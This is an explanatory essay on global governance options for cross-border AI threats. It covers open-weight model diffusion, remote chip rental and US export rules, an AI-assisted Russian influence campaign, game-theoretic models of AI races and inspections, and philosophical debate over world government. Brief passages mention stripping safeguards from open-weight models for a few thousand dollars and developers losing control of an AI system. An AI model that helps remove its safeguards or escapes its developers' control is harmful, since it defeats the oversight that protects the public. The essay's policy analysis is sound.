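# Global regulatory bodies or global government: institutional options for AI threats that cross borders

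## What makes an AI threat borderless, and what kinds of authority could answer it?

Companies and governments build, rent and use artificial intelligence (AI) across national borders, but about 200 separate states hold most of the power to make and enforce law. Some AI threats therefore begin in one country and cause harm in another, whose courts and police cannot reach the source. Politicians, scholars and AI companies have proposed many ways to close that gap. The mildest proposals would have states share warnings but otherwise keep to their own laws. Others would create an international agency with inspectors, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The most far-reaching proposal is a single world government, which has never existed. The United Nations (UN), the nearest thing to one, mostly advises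 and coordinates.

AI dangers cross borders by quite different routes, and a state acting alone can do much more about some of them than about others. This complicates the usual argument for acting above the level of the state, which is that national regulation cannot be enough because the effects of AI cross borders, and that humanity has a moral duty to manage the risks together. *The case for global governance of AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2024) makes roughly this argument.

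### How the dangers travel

The simplest route across borders is copying. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the rental platform Airbnb runs Chinese models on servers in the United States to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on a Chinese one, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

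The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) stressed that such models are hard to trace because a user can download one once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. Users can also remove the safeguards. The committee estimated that doing so for the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars of computing. According to one American developer, that model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

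The chairmen write as rivals of China, and much of their complaint is about commercial dependence rather than danger. The United States also keeps full authority over American users. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Congress can do that on its own, but it cannot recall the file or govern people who use it in other countries. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

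People can use compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, from another country without moving any hardware. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent time on the same chips in a third country and use them over the internet. This was legal in August 2026, when a US agency was still mapping how firms did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). By 12 November, Chinese firms were trying to rent capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*). Days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, issued a tighter rule, which it presented as a way to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by computing remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026).

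Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the rule, which requires a US licence for advanced chips going into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned firm. Sellers seem to have gone further than the rule requires. According to Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026), they reportedly told cloud companies that they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The United States used its control over a product that businesses want to change what they do in other countries, without a treaty, an international body or a vote by the five governments. This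 method will work for as long as that control lasts.

Attacks and propaganda travel over networks, and one operation may touch half a dozen jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, described a Russian campaign that the company named Dark Clark. The operators appeared to be in Russia, where OpenAI does not offer its models, and they connected through private networks that disguise a user's location. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they ran a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It employed local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though some of the work seemed to target politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT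 to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

The campaign's effect is uncertain. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one, but people who write such reports have a strong incentive to exaggerate. OpenAI thought the campaign closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the labour made easier. The legal difficulty also predates AI. OpenAI could close accounts but not arrest the operators, and neither Argentina nor Ukraine could arrest them while they stayed in Russia.

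Discoveries cross borders differently, because people in different countries can make the same one independently. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect everyone who uses these methods, and a capable model in any laboratory might find them. As the companies noted, "American labs are not the only research labs." They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the flaws. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. This may well have been prudent, but it left banks and ministries in every other country dependent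 on what two companies and one government decided among themselves.

The last route is an accident or misuse so severe that one country's unsafe system harms everyone, for instance because its developers lose control of it. This has never happened on a global scale. It is the most disputed of the dangers, and it leads some people to call for the strongest institutions. Coeckelbergh, who is sceptical about AI of human-level intelligence, thinks the case for global governance holds without it. But it greatly affects the choice of institution. A state can ban a foreign model, rebut a foreign lie or replace a weak cipher, but even the strictest domestic regulation would not protect it from a severe enough failure abroad.

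### Sovereignty, treaties and what lies above them

States are sovereign, which means each has the legal right to govern its territory without outside command, except where it has agreed otherwise. They often do agree otherwise, usually by treaty, a written agreement that binds its members under international law. Some treaties only record promises. Others create an intergovernmental organisation, such as the IAEA, which has only the powers its member states give it. A body has supranational authority if its decisions bind member states even when a member objects, and sometimes bind firms and people directly. The European Union (EU) is the standard example.

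Global governance consists of the rules, bodies and practices through which states and others manage shared problems with no authority above them. A world government would be a single political authority over all of humanity that makes binding law and can enforce it without the consent of states. Supporters have hoped it would end war, while critics have feared it would lead to tyranny. People often confuse world government with global governance. Coeckelbergh argues that the charge that global governance of AI must be undemocratic assumes a world government, whereas global governance can also take the form of agencies, councils or international agreements.

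### Five levels of authority

States could grant an international authority several distinct powers that go beyond a shared warning but stop short of world government. These can be ordered by how much a state gives up.

| Level | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | May a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of information | Members agree on what to report | Nobody | Yes, at any time |
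| 2. Common standards | Members jointly, usually by consensus | Each state, on its own territory | Yes, and it can often decline a single standard |
| 3. Inspection | Members, by treaty; the agency works out technical detail | Inspectors report breaches; states decide on penalties | Usually, after a period of notice |
| 4. Binding decisions | A council or a majority, over a member's objection if need be | Member states, under a legal duty | Often, after notice, but it must comply until then |
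| 5. Direct authority with force | The authority's own lawmaking body | Its own officials, courts and police | Only if the authority's constitution allows it |

Sharing information would have partly addressed the cryptographic weaknesses. Governments could agree that any government that learns of such a flaw will tell the others' cybersecurity agencies. The obstacle is trust, because governments spy on one another and a warning about a broken cipher can also help an attacker.

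States could agree on common standards for releasing open-weight models, such as a rule that developers must test a model's hacking ability before they publish its weights. Each state would then write the rule into its own law and enforce it. A government that wanted to attract developers could enforce the rule loosely, and other states might not find out.

Inspectors might visit data centres to learn who rents the chips and for what purpose. They could not stop anybody, but they would report what they found, and the member states would decide whether to penalise the offender, which might be an ally or a supplier.

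When a state joins a body that can make binding decisions, it consents in advance to decisions that it has not seen and may vote against, whereas under weaker arrangements it accepts each obligation separately. A council could order a halt to training some class of model, and an outvoted member would be legally required to comply. But the member's own police would have to enforce the order, so the state could still defy it in practice. A body with direct authority and its own force would remove that possibility, because its officers could enter a data centre in any member country and switch it off, whatever the local government thought.

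Greater authority helps more with some dangers than with others. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copies sit on private machines all over the world, and even a police force with global powers would struggle to find them all. An authority over open-weight models therefore has to act before release to have much effect. With rented compute, it can still intervene after a customer has gained access, because the chips stay in large data centers and the provider can cut the customer off.

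### Where existing bodies stand

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 member states one vote. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's budget and internal business, so its authority is near the bottom of the scale, somewhere between exchanging information and setting voluntary standards.

The UN Security Council is part of the same organisation but has far more authority. Under the UN Charter, every member must carry out its decisions on peace and security, including the 178 states that have no seat on it. It can order sanctions and authorise the use of force, but it relies on states to apply the sanctions and supply the troops. The Charter contains no procedure for leaving, though Indonesia walked out in 1965 and came back the next year. The larger limit is the veto held by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI developers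 are American and Chinese, so either government could block any decision against itself.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) spans more than one level. Its members make rules by consensus, as with common standards. But if one member complains about another, a panel rules on the dispute, and the ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, typically with higher tariffs, but it imposes no fines. Relying on retaliation favours countries with large markets. Enforcement also depends on the members' goodwill. In December 2019 the WTO's appeal court lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments, and a losing party could then stall a case by appealing to a court that could not sit. Any member may leave on six months' notice.

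The EU goes furthest. In most fields, a qualified majority of member governments and the elected European Parliament can together pass laws that bind the outvoted states. Many of these laws apply directly to firms and people, and the European Commission can fine companies, including foreign ones that do business in the EU. The EU therefore has the direct reach of the fifth level but not its means of force, and it relies on national courts and police to compel compliance. Members can also leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

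A common objection to global rules on AI is that states will never hand over enough sovereignty for them to work. Coeckelbergh answers that states did agree on common rules or bodies for aviation, nuclear technology and climate change. These precedents sit fairly low on the scale, however. The UN's climate panel pools scientific findings, civil aviation runs mainly on standards that each state applies itself, and the IAEA inspects. The precedents are good evidence that states will accept inspection on a matter of security, but weak evidence that they will accept anything stronger. The Security Council and the EU do take binding decisions, but the great powers can veto the Security Council's decisions, and the EU grew over decades among neighbouring countries.

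"Regulatory body" thus covers much of the scale, from a standards office that nobody has to obey to a supranational regulator that fines companies. "World government" covers only the top, and only where the authority extends to all of humanity. Institutions also vary in subject matter and membership, independently of their strength. The EU has strong powers over 27 countries, while the Security Council has strong powers over nearly the whole world but only in one field. An agency with its own police and worldwide jurisdiction over only large AI data centres would be hard to classify, because it would enforce law without the consent of states but have no power over their taxes, schools or armies. Much of the disagreement between those who want a strong AI agency and those who fear one is about whether such a narrow power would stay narrow.

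## When can separate states handle a shared danger, and when do they need a common authority?

The need for a common authority depends largely on how much each state gains by leaving the work to others. Protection against a shared danger is often a public good, because one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest and nobody can exclude a country that did not contribute. Each government then has a reason to free-ride, relying on protection that others provide. Within a country, the state overcomes free-riding with taxes, laws and police. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought agreements were worth little without a common power to enforce them. Yet states eradicated smallpox and are phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without any such power above them.

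The economist Scott Barrett has tried to explain why some of these efforts succeed and others fail. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) starts from the absence of a world government. Any arrangement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each state must find it worthwhile to join and comply, given how the others will respond.

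### Five kinds of shared problem

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes five kinds of problem. Some need only a single best effort. A country that deflects an asteroid protects everybody, and the American developers of the polio vaccines gave the whole world a way to fight the disease. A sound repair for broken cryptography, or a published method for making AI models safer, would work the same way. A country that expects to gain more than the whole cost has reason to pay for such a good alone. Otherwise a few countries can share the cost, as European states did for the physics laboratory CERN. These problems require little common authority beyond an arrangement for sharing the result.

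With a weakest-link problem, the country that does least decides the outcome. Smallpox would have survived if one country had failed to eliminate it. The release of dangerous open-weight models is similar, since a single permissive country can supply the whole world, but the incentives differ. The last country with smallpox had strong reasons of its own to get rid of it, and Barrett thinks coordination and money for countries too poor to act should have been enough. About $98 million in international aid helped secure benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year. But the last country to permit risky AI releases might attract every developer that other countries had turned away. Money and advice would not remove that temptation, so other countries would probably need inspections and some way to put pressure on the holdout.

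The outcome of an aggregate-effort problem depends on the sum of what everyone does. Greenhouse gas emissions are the usual example, and the worldwide volume of AI-assisted fraud and propaganda is a reasonable parallel. Small countries can stay out without ruining the effort, as Anomaly (2009) notes of Monaco and climate change in a review of *Why Cooperate?*. Common standards may achieve a good deal, though strict rules in some countries can push the harmful activity into others. The largest contributors may also need a stronger incentive.

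Mutual restraint means that states agree not to do something each would like to do. A complete ban on ozone-destroying chemicals could leave every country better off, but each would prefer a ban that exempted itself. An agreement to stop training more capable AI models would have the same weakness. Such agreements need a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it, imposed by an international authority or by other states.

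Coordination problems are the easiest for separate states to handle. Pilots and air traffic controllers need a common language, for example, and an airline that didn't use it would mainly endanger itself. Common formats for reporting AI accidents or labelling AI-generated content would need a body to choose the standard but hardly any enforcement. In a talk on climate policy, Barrett said the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and suggested that negotiators use it for coordination.

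The classification assumes that countries want the good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods when it is unclear how many people have any opinion on them. A pause in AI development raises a similar problem, because a government may refuse to join if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. That government is disagreeing about whether the pause is a good at all, rather than free-riding, and better enforcement will not settle the disagreement.

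### A temptation to race

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain AI development or race ahead. In the table, the first number is what State A gets and the second is what State B gets.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

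Now add inspectors who catch a racer with probability *p*, and a penalty that costs a caught racer *s*. On average, racing brings 4 − *ps* against a state that restrains and 2 − *ps* against one that races. Restraint still brings 3 and 1. Racing was worth exactly one point more in both cases, so restraint becomes the best choice when

*p* × *s* > 1.

With a penalty of 2, the inspectors must catch more than half of all racers to deter racing. If the penalty is below 1, racing is profitable even when every racer is caught, so no amount of inspection can deter it.

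Other states can often impose the penalty that the condition requires. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, restricted trade with countries outside it. According to *Earth stewardship*, this helped turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination problem, in which a country wants to take part if enough others do. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals also helped, as Anomaly points out, and rich countries covered poor countries' extra costs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, examined such links between trade and public goods more generally and found that they can at best produce a coordination game, so countries must still expect enough others to join.

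Barrett adds that a threat must be both severe and credible. The punishment must hurt the offender more than compliance would, and those who impose it must be better off doing so than backing down. These requirements conflict when the offender is a great power, because cutting off a large market or a main supplier of technology also hurts everyone who does it. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, other countries went ahead without the United States. Even the euro countries, which had agreed rules on government deficits, failed to punish France and Germany for breaking them in 2003. A coalition that could deter a small state from hosting a forbidden AI project might have no penalty that is both severe and credible against the United States or China.

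The rival can sometimes supply the penalty by ending its own restraint. If B discovers A's cheating in time and starts racing too, A gets 2 instead of 4, a penalty of 2. The threat is credible because carrying it out raises B's own payoff from 1 to 2. However, the threat does not help two states that are already racing.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two leading AI powers that relies on this kind of response. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each side, undetected cheating 3.2 and a mutual race 1.0. Compared with restraint, a government that cheats gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught in time, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. But a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it, which may be far too high if one success is catastrophic.

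Being "timely" becomes harder as a pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project started later would advance faster. A country six months behind would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader if it started when the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later. Inspectors would have to work faster, at a rising cost, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on guesses about national interests and on computing power doubling every six months. Still, the effect of added chips on the speed of a secret project is a good reason to limit the growth of compute during a pause, as well as the training of models.

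### When assurance is enough

Some rivals do not want to exploit each other's restraint. Suppose a lone racer gets 2 in the table instead of 4, perhaps because both governments now expect a reckless project to harm its owner too. Each state then prefers to restrain if the other restrains, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and states end up in the worse outcome, mutual racing, only if they fear that the other will race.

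This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*, restraint gives A an average payoff of 1 + 2*q*, while racing gives A 2 whatever B does. A should restrain if *q* is above one half. An inspector who can persuade each side that the other is probably complying is therefore enough to get both to restrain, without any penalty.

According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed rivalry between states in both ways in 1978. Real agreements often mix the two. Barrett's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* observes that countries are tempted to free-ride on emission cuts but may also be unwilling to make them without assurance that others will follow. Kaplow argues in a 2022 article that members of the nuclear non-proliferation regime comply only so long as others do, and that a regime's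 track record reassures members that others are complying.

Which game fits AI depends on what governments believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If governments consider that outcome bad enough, both pause without any agreement. If they consider it less bad than losing to the rival, both race. Between these extremes, the states may face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. Citing expert statements and opinion polls, Roussel and colleagues think the room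 for a moratorium is limited but growing. That evidence is rather indirect, since governments may not share the public's fears.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. It also explicitly assumes that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own security. It takes these premises from advocates of racing so that it can argue against them on their own terms. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake, or did not understand the risk, might behave quite differently.

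### Repeated dealings and their limits

Even in a prisoners' dilemma, states can sometimes cooperate without a common authority because they usually meet again. Under the original payoffs, each state could exercise restraint until the other races, then race for ever. A state that cheats would gain 1 in the first round, by getting 4 instead of 3, and lose 1 in every later round, by getting 2 instead of 3. If each round leads to another with probability *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d* / (1 − *d*). This exceeds 1 when *d* is above one half, so the expected loss from cheating is then greater than the gain.

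The calculation holds only if the rival notices the cheating after one round. If the cheating stays hidden for three rounds, *d* must exceed about 0.79, and if it stays hidden forever, no value is high enough. The threat also works only if there are later rounds. A state that could gain permanent superiority from one secret project would have no later rounds to fear. Barrett (1999) calls the lack of a central authority fatal to the common good when states play a prisoners' dilemma only once.

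The number of parties also matters. The United States and Canada can each threaten to resume polluting the Great Lakes if the other does, and Barrett considers such threats between two countries always credible under certain conditions. When a hundred countries supply a good, those that stop supplying it to punish one cheat also hurt themselves and every country that complied. An AI pause between two governments is therefore more promising than one that must hold among dozens of states and companies. The case for a common authority is strongest where cheating is hard to detect, many actors could cheat, and the effects of a single successful violation cannot be undone.

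*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how two firms might restrain an AI race without an outside enforcer. The firms continually choose how fast to develop, while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can persist, and when the risk is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable. However, the firms in the model observe each other and know how the risk rises. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

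### When information raises the risk

Some models of technology races suggest that inspection has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in ability and choose how cautious to be. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus caution builds the first powerful AI. The less cautious that team was, the more likely a disaster is.

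The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the chance of disaster in a race between two teams. If each team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, and ability varies over a range twice as wide as caution, the chance is zero when neither team knows anybody's ability, including its own. It rises to 33% when each knows only its own ability and to about 42% when each knows both teams' abilities. Teams that don't know either ability have little reason to take risks, whereas a team that knows its rival is close behind can see that slightly less caution may decide the race.

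This result changes when luck can affect who wins. In the original model the highest score always wins, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker state win sometimes. The risk is then lower when states know their rivals' abilities as well as their own, unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. States take more safety precautions when they learn they are far apart in ability and fewer when they learn they are close.

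Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 spurred the United States to launch its own satellite within four months. In the missile race, by contrast, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength, and the US Air Force expected it to have hundreds of missiles by 1959. When the United States learned the actual number in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The examples fit the model but do not test it, and other motives were at work in each.

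Neither model includes an agreement to restrain development. The information in both models is about how capable a rival is, whereas treaty inspectors would mainly report whether a rival had kept its promise. Inspectors might therefore do better to report breaches promptly but not disclose how close the parties are in capability.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make a race either safer or more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart development once they stop, each suspecting that the other may be of a kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

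These models also assume that players calculate well. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard will hold back from a risky technology until it catches up, provided that hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. People may be less patient than that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human players choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Governments may behave differently from individuals in a game, but the result is a reason not to count on the losing side to slow down.

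## What are the arguments for and against a world government?

If separate states cannot stop one another from taking risks that endanger everybody, one answer is to put an authority above them all. Hobbes gave the classic argument for such an authority within a country. Without a government, he reasoned, even a weak person can kill a strong one, so everybody lives in fear and would gain by obeying a common power that keeps the peace. He did not extend the argument to states. In *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that states protect their subjects' work, so rivalry between states does not cause the misery that individuals would suffer without government. He also thought leagues between states could be useful while they lasted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), this was the first statement of the view that a world state is unnecessary.

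### The bomb and the one-world movement

Hobbes's exception for states depends on their being much harder to destroy than people. Nuclear weapons made that doubtful, since missiles can cross any border and a few warheads can ruin a country that an army would have needed years to conquer. Proposals for a world government peaked in the 1940s and 1950s. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, name the physicist Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among its champions. In a 1947 open letter to the UN General Assembly, Einstein called for the people to elect delegates directly and for the Assembly to have authority over the Security Council.

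The movement for world government extended beyond a small group of worried scientists. *The Universal Republic* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2024) lists Winston Churchill, Jawaharlal Nehru and Martin Luther King among the movement's supporters. At the Pan-African Congress of 1945, anticolonial leaders including Kwame Nkrumah and Jomo Kenyatta demanded independence for Black Africa, subject to "inevitable world unity and federation". But the Cold War divided the governments that would have had to unite, and the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for an international atomic authority, was never adopted.

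Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, cites two objections by the philosopher Gregory Kavka to the one-world reasoning. The first is that nuclear deterrence protects states in a way that nothing protects people in Hobbes's lawless condition. A country that launches a nuclear attack can expect to be destroyed in return, so states may prefer a tense stand-off to a government above them, as they did in the Cold War. The second is that Hobbes was explaining why people should obey an existing government, and creating one is harder. Parties that distrust each other may all refuse to disarm first, even if each would be better off under a government.

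Retaliation is a weaker protection against some of the dangers of AI. It may deter a government from attacking, but it cannot prevent an accident or deter a small group that nobody can identify. Kavka's point about creating a government applies to AI just as it does to nuclear weapons.

### Wendt's prediction

Wendt, a political scientist, accepts that fear of war is not enough to produce a world state and adds another motive, the desire for recognition. People and groups want others to treat them as having a legitimate standing and rights, and they will sometimes die for it. An arrangement that denies some of them recognition is unstable in the long run, because the excluded will resist and coercing them takes a lot of resources. Meanwhile, military rivalry makes weapons steadily more destructive and war less tolerable.

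Wendt combines these two pressures in a sequence of five stages. States begin as enemies with no rights against one another. Because conquest is costly and conquered peoples rebel, states come to accept each other's sovereignty, though they still fight limited wars. As those wars grow deadlier, citizens become less willing to die in them and states learn to settle disputes peacefully. A single aggressor could still threaten this peaceful society, so its members have a reason to promise mutual defence. Even then, any state could withdraw from the promise, rearm and kill foreigners on its own judgment. Wendt argues that recognition is hardly recognition if it depends on somebody else's goodwill, so individuals and weaker states will press for an authority that can enforce it. He expects great powers to give way eventually, as destructive weapons spread to those they have refused to recognise.

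The resulting world state could have quite limited powers. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) limited it to decisions about organised violence and left taxes, schools and culture to today's countries, which could even keep their armies. Such a state would be less alarming but also less capable, because an authority that relies on its members' armies may be unable to coerce the member with the strongest one.

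As evidence of the trend, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, compared with fewer than 200 states today. But the number of states has risen since 1945, mostly because colonies became independent. Wendt counts this as support too, because colonised peoples were fighting for recognition and will join something larger only once they have it. If both mergers and break-ups support the theory, though, the number of states is a weak test of it. Wendt also cited the EU's growing unity and the growing use of UN authorisation for war. Since then, the United Kingdom has left the EU, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 without UN authorisation.

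Wendt's theory allows for setbacks of this kind but sets no limit on their number or length. His only estimate of timing is a guess that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, rejects the claim of inevitability altogether, arguing that very little except death is beyond human free will. Recognition and the growing destructiveness of war are plausible reasons for states to integrate further, but they do not make a world state certain. A world state that emerged in two centuries would also be too late to help with an AI danger that arrived in ten years.

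### Dangers that might require strong global control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world government, a global dictatorship and a machine that ruled everyone would all be singletons. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, offers a reason humanity might need one. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition.

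According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his argument, Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He calls the world semi-anarchic because states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose, and because there is no reliable way to make states act together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would probably use a terrible weapon if they could.

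Suppose anybody could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. A treaty between governments would do little by itself, because the danger would come from individuals. Every country would need nearly total surveillance, and one country that failed could put the rest at risk. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device that continuously records what they do. If the danger were instead that great powers each had a reason to strike first, the remedy would be to control governments, which would not require watching ordinary citizens. A world government might provide either kind of control, but it is not obviously the only institution that could. National police forces could in principle deal with the home-made bomb if every state kept its own force effective.

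The argument also depends on what technology will bring. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The clearest parallel in AI today is probably an open-weight model that can help with cyberattacks. Such models are a serious problem, but the known damage is far below Bostrom's threshold.

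In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue more generally that a world system of governance would lower the risk of human extinction by making wars between great powers less likely, reducing the pressure to develop dangerous technology quickly, and making cooperation easier. To show the stakes, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same each century, it would add up to about 84% over a thousand years.

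The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether political unity would help enough. The United States already has a reason to protect its own 4.2% of humanity, so by this measure a world state's reason to protect everybody would be only about twenty times stronger. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit comes from ending great-power rivalry rather than from caring about more people. This is a good answer, since a government that understands a risk may take it anyway for fear of falling behind. But their "world system" can be either a voluntary union of states or a world state, so the argument supports ending the rivalry more than it supports a world government in particular.

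### Could anyone create one?

Critics of world government question whether it is feasible, desirable and necessary. Doubts about feasibility are as old as the proposals. In about 1306 the French lawyer Pierre Dubois predicted that an attempt to rule the whole world would bring endless wars and rebellions. Rousseau thought a plan to unite Europe was perfectly rational, but that it could only be achieved by a revolution that might do more harm at once than the union would prevent for ages. The attempt to create a global authority also risked war in the 1940s, when Russell was willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons.

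The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi gives the most thorough recent defence of world government in *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think* (2025). Koenig-Archibugi argues that resistance to a union imposed by force would be insurmountable, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and 27 million people worldwide are in active military and paramilitary service. States would have to pool their sovereignty voluntarily, as the American states, the Australian colonies and the members of the EU did. A worldwide union would require favourable political conditions in many places at the same time, which Koenig-Archibugi considers unlikely but not impossible.

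The "universal republic" that Koenig-Archibugi describes would be a democratic federation with its own taxes and means of coercion, but most decisions would stay with national and local governments. It could start with some countries and admit others later, which makes it easier to begin. However, a union without the United States or China could not directly control the companies that develop the most capable AI, and those two governments have the most independence to lose by joining.

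### Tyranny with nowhere to flee

The best-known argument that a world state would be undesirable comes from Immanuel Kant. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would destroy the seeds of good and then collapse into anarchy. Yet Kant also believed that reason demanded a world republic. He settled for a voluntary league of free states, and scholars still disagree about why.

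Pauline Kleingeld argues that Kant opposed a world state only if it was created by violence. Arthur Ripstein similarly reads Kant's remark about despotism as a rejection of colonialism. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, finds this unconvincing, because Kant accepted that most states had begun in violence and could still reform themselves. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka think Kant feared the loss of cultural diversity, but Fang answers that Kant did not believe a state needed a single culture. Ingeborg Maus thinks Kant's concern was that democracy cannot work across such a large territory. Fang objects that Kant did not treat democracy as the opposite of despotism. Kant considered a government despotic when the same people made the laws and carried them out, so a monarchy could avoid despotism but a direct democracy could not.

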